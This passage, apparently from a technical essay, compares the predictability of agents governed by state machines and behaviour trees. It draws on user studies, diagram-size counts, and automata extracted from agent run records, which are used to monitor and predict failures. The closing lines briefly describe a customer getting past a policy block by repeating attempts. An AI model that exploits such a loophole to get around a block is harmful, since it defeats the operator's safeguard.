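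On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent was predictable but usually wrong, taking nearly the same path each time. Such cases made up 61% of the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent of the four models. A state machine whose sub-tasks are written in the wrong order has the same weakness.

Counting different sequences can exaggerate how irregular an agent is because, as *GraphACM* (2026) points out, a single extra action makes a run count as a new sequence. The paper proposes merging equivalent situations from different runs into one graph node, then measuring how often the runs take the same next action at each node. By this measure, a run in which a pen-building agent stopped once to look around would still match its other runs at almost every node.

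### What people can read, predict and edit

Entropy describes how well an observer could predict an agent if they knew every probability, but real observers do worse. In an experiment in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022), three groups of only ten people each watched ten recordings of a learned policy moving through a small grid world, then tried to identify how the same policy would behave when it started in a different room. The group that saw randomly chosen recordings was right 4% of the time, compared with 15% for the group that saw critical moments and 36% for the group that saw recordings starting from altered situations. In a second test, with 17 to 21 people per group, participants predicted whether the policy would succeed and were right 63% to 69% of the time.

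A state machine's diagram lists every state that can come next, so Iovino and colleagues argue that an operator can foresee its next action more easily than a behaviour tree's. A tree may jump to any branch at the next tick, so they expect its operators to need more training, although software that highlights the running branch helps. They did not test this on operators.

*Effects of specifying robotic missions in behavior trees and state machines* (Dragule, Bainomugisha and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which end users specified robot missions and saw little difference between the two notations. Participants rated both above 3 out of 5 for comprehension and gave state machines slightly higher marks for usability. The experiment used Groot for trees and FlexBE for state machines (Dragule, 2026), so the small difference may reflect the software more than the notation.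 The ratings also measure how well participants felt they understood a mission, which may differ from how well they could predict it. The researchers concluded that end users need basic training in both notations, as well as in programming and robotics.

Writing a procedure is harder than these ratings suggest. Styrud and colleagues asked 60 people, mostly engineering or computing students and professional developers, to build behaviour trees for a simulated robot. On a five-point scale, their average familiarity was 3.9 with programming but only 2.1 with behaviour trees. After a five-minute video and five minutes of practice, they had 15 minutes for each task, such as setting a table. The researchers set 0 as the score of a tree that does nothing and 100 as the best score anyone achieved:

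| Who built the tree | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 30 |
| Person with an AI assistant | 91 |
| Assistant alone, after a person had set the goal | 88 |

The assistant combined a language model, a planner and two search methods. People using it averaged 43 without the planner and 40 without the language model, so neither component was enough by itself. The result supports having a program draft the procedure, but the person's edits added only three points. The program could automatically score the goals in these tasks, and an expert's corrections should matter more when only the expert knows the rules.

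None of these studies compared how well people predict the same agent with and without a state machine. It is reasonable to infer from how the state machine works that people would predict the constrained agent better.

### How the notations grow

*An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures* (2021) defines a control structure as readable if its visual layout corresponds closely to the robot's behaviour. A large diagram can be unreadable by this definition even though every rule in it is explicit. Iovino and colleagues estimated how many boxes and arrows each notation needs for a robot with *M* actions that can recover from disturbances. The *M* actions include any emergency states, such as recharging the battery, which the robot can enter from any other state.

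| Notation | Elements | 6 actions | 20 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tree | 7*M* − 1 | 41 | 139 |
| State machine, no emergency states | 5*M* + 4 | 34 | 104 |
| State machine, one emergency state | 6*M* + 3 | 39 | 123 |
| State machine, four emergency states | 9*M* | 54 | 180 |
| Hierarchical state machine that copies a tree | 36*M* − 3 | 213 | 717 |

By this count, a state machine has the smaller diagram until it has two emergency states. Each additional emergency state adds an arrow from every other state, and the arrows begin to cross. Trees also have the advantage that a reader can collapse a whole branch into one box. The hierarchical machine takes about five times as many elements to draw as the tree it copies.

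Editing effort follows a similar pattern. In a fetching task with four actions, adding a final docking step took eight changes to the tree and five to the state machine, while adding a safer alternative route took two changes to the tree and four to the state machine. Adding a recharging routine took eight in both. The difference grows when the expert wants to change which of several emergencies comes first. This requires swapping two branches in a tree, but in a state machine the expert has to edit the code of every state that can lead to those emergencies.

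Structures that a program extracts from demonstrations can be much larger than those an expert writes. In *Learning Hierarchical Task Networks with Preferences from Unannotated Demonstrations* (Chen, Shrivatsav and colleagues, 2020), just ten recordings of people making salad produced a graph with 138 nodes and 155 arrows. The program then reduces the graph to a hierarchy of tasks, which is easier to read.

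### State machines extracted from an agent's records

An engineer can also leave the agent unconstrained and work out a state machine from its records afterwards. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, did this for twelve public collections of runs by agents that wrote software, browsed the web or served customers. Their program works in four steps:

1. It turns each message in a run into an activity, usually the name of the tool that the agent called.
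2. It stores all the runs in a tree, where runs with the same beginning share a branch.
3. It merges all points that follow the same activity, which leaves one machine state per activity and one for the start.
4. It deletes any transition that occurred only once, unless that was the only way out of its state.

The resulting machines had between 7 and 43 states, and the program built each in a fraction of a second. They made the next step much easier to predict. On five of the collections, the average uncertainty about the next activity was 2.44 bits when only the frequency of each activity was known. Knowing the current machine state reduced it to 0.93 bits, equivalent to going from more than five equally likely options to about two. These figures are for a single step, so they are not comparable with the 1.6 bits for the whole order of the pen task.

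The machine also helped a language model predict an agent's next step. Cho and colleagues compared it with Agent Workflow Memory, which supplies typical sequences from successful runs. The model predicted more accurately with the machine on all eight collections they tested. On web browsing, for example, it was right 81.2% of the time with the machine and 65.5% with Agent Workflow Memory. For the phone company's agents, accuracy was only 45.6% with the machine, compared with 28.5%. On the retail tasks, the model was right 65.1% of the time when it received a short list of likely continuations, but only 52.2% when it received the whole machine.

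A classifier predicted failure well on finished runs, using features such as how often a run visited each state and how many errors occurred there. Given one failed and one successful run, it rated the failed one as riskier up to 94% of the time, depending on the collection, and 80% for a software-repair agent.

Early warnings were weaker. A monitor for the same repair agent raised its alarm about a third of the way through a run on average, and scored 0.904 on F1, a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms. But 84% of these runs failed, so a monitor that flagged every run would have scored 0.914. When the researchers used the machine's features to rank unfinished runs by risk, a failing run ranked above a successful one 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

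In the customer-service collections, a state machine built from one language model's runs could replay 96% to 99% of the steps in another model's runs. The possible orders of steps therefore seem to depend more on the tools and tasks than on the choice of model.

### An observed pattern and an enforced rule

An extracted machine describes what agents have done, but it can also permit runs that none of them made. Suppose every recorded pen run used one of the three correct orders. Some runs start by finding animals, and in others luring comes straight after finding animals. The extraction program merges the points just after finding animals because both follow the same activity, so its machine accepts a run that finds animals, lures them, closes the gate and ends without building a pen. The expert's graph rejects this run because it records all finished sub-tasks.

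Cho and colleagues measured the same weakness. When they deleted one step from each real run, their machines rejected 61% to 98% of the altered runs, depending on the collection. The rate was lowest for the phone company's agents, whose policy depends heavily on doing every step in order.

A transition that is missing from an extracted machine may just be rare. If no early exit occurs in 1,000 runs, one can be 95% confident that it happens in fewer than 0.3% of runs, as long as future tasks resemble the recorded ones. The researchers' formula requires about 700 runs for a 95% chance of seeing all 51 transitions of one machine if each occurs in at least 1% of runs, and about 69,000 if each occurs in one run out of 10,000. The program also deletes most transitions that were recorded only once, so a dangerous exit could be missing from the diagram even after it has happened.

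The observed machine contains information that the expert's rules lack. The pen graph permits three orders but does not show which of them the agent uses, or how often the agent gets stuck between two sub-tasks. An expert can compare the two machines before enforcing the rules. An observed transition that the rules forbid is either a violation or a sign that the rules are too strict, and a permitted transition that never occurs may mean that the agent lacks a skill. The comparison is easiest for agents that call tools by name. For an agent that presses keys, a classifier would first have to identify the activities, and its mistakes would appear in the observed machine.

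### When predictability is a drawback

A game character that always works in the same order can look mechanical, but a learned component does not necessarily look more human than a scripted one. In the house-building task, judges thought the KAIROS team's engineered agent, which wandered at random, looked more human than the version with a learned walking policy. The fighter of Broll and colleagues chose its targets as people do but never dodged, so the way a character moves can matter as much as the order of its actions. A designer who wants more variety can have the program pick one of the permitted orders at random. For the pen, this gives up to 1.6 bits of variation, and every order is still correct.

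Opponents can exploit a state machine that always follows the same order of sub-tasks. Suppose an agent can attack a base through either of two gates, and the defender can guard only one. If the state machine always chooses the left gate, the defender soon learns to wait there. If it chooses at random with equal probability, the defender can guess right only half the time, however many games they have watched. The expert can still require the agent to collect its weapons before attacking. The machine records its choice of gate immediately in a log that the agent's operator can read and the defender cannot, so the operator still knows where the agent will attack.

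Random choice does not help when a rule itself is flawed. For example, a customer who discovered that PolicyGuide lets a repeated attempt through could keep pressing the agent to try again. The company would have to make the block apply to every attempt.
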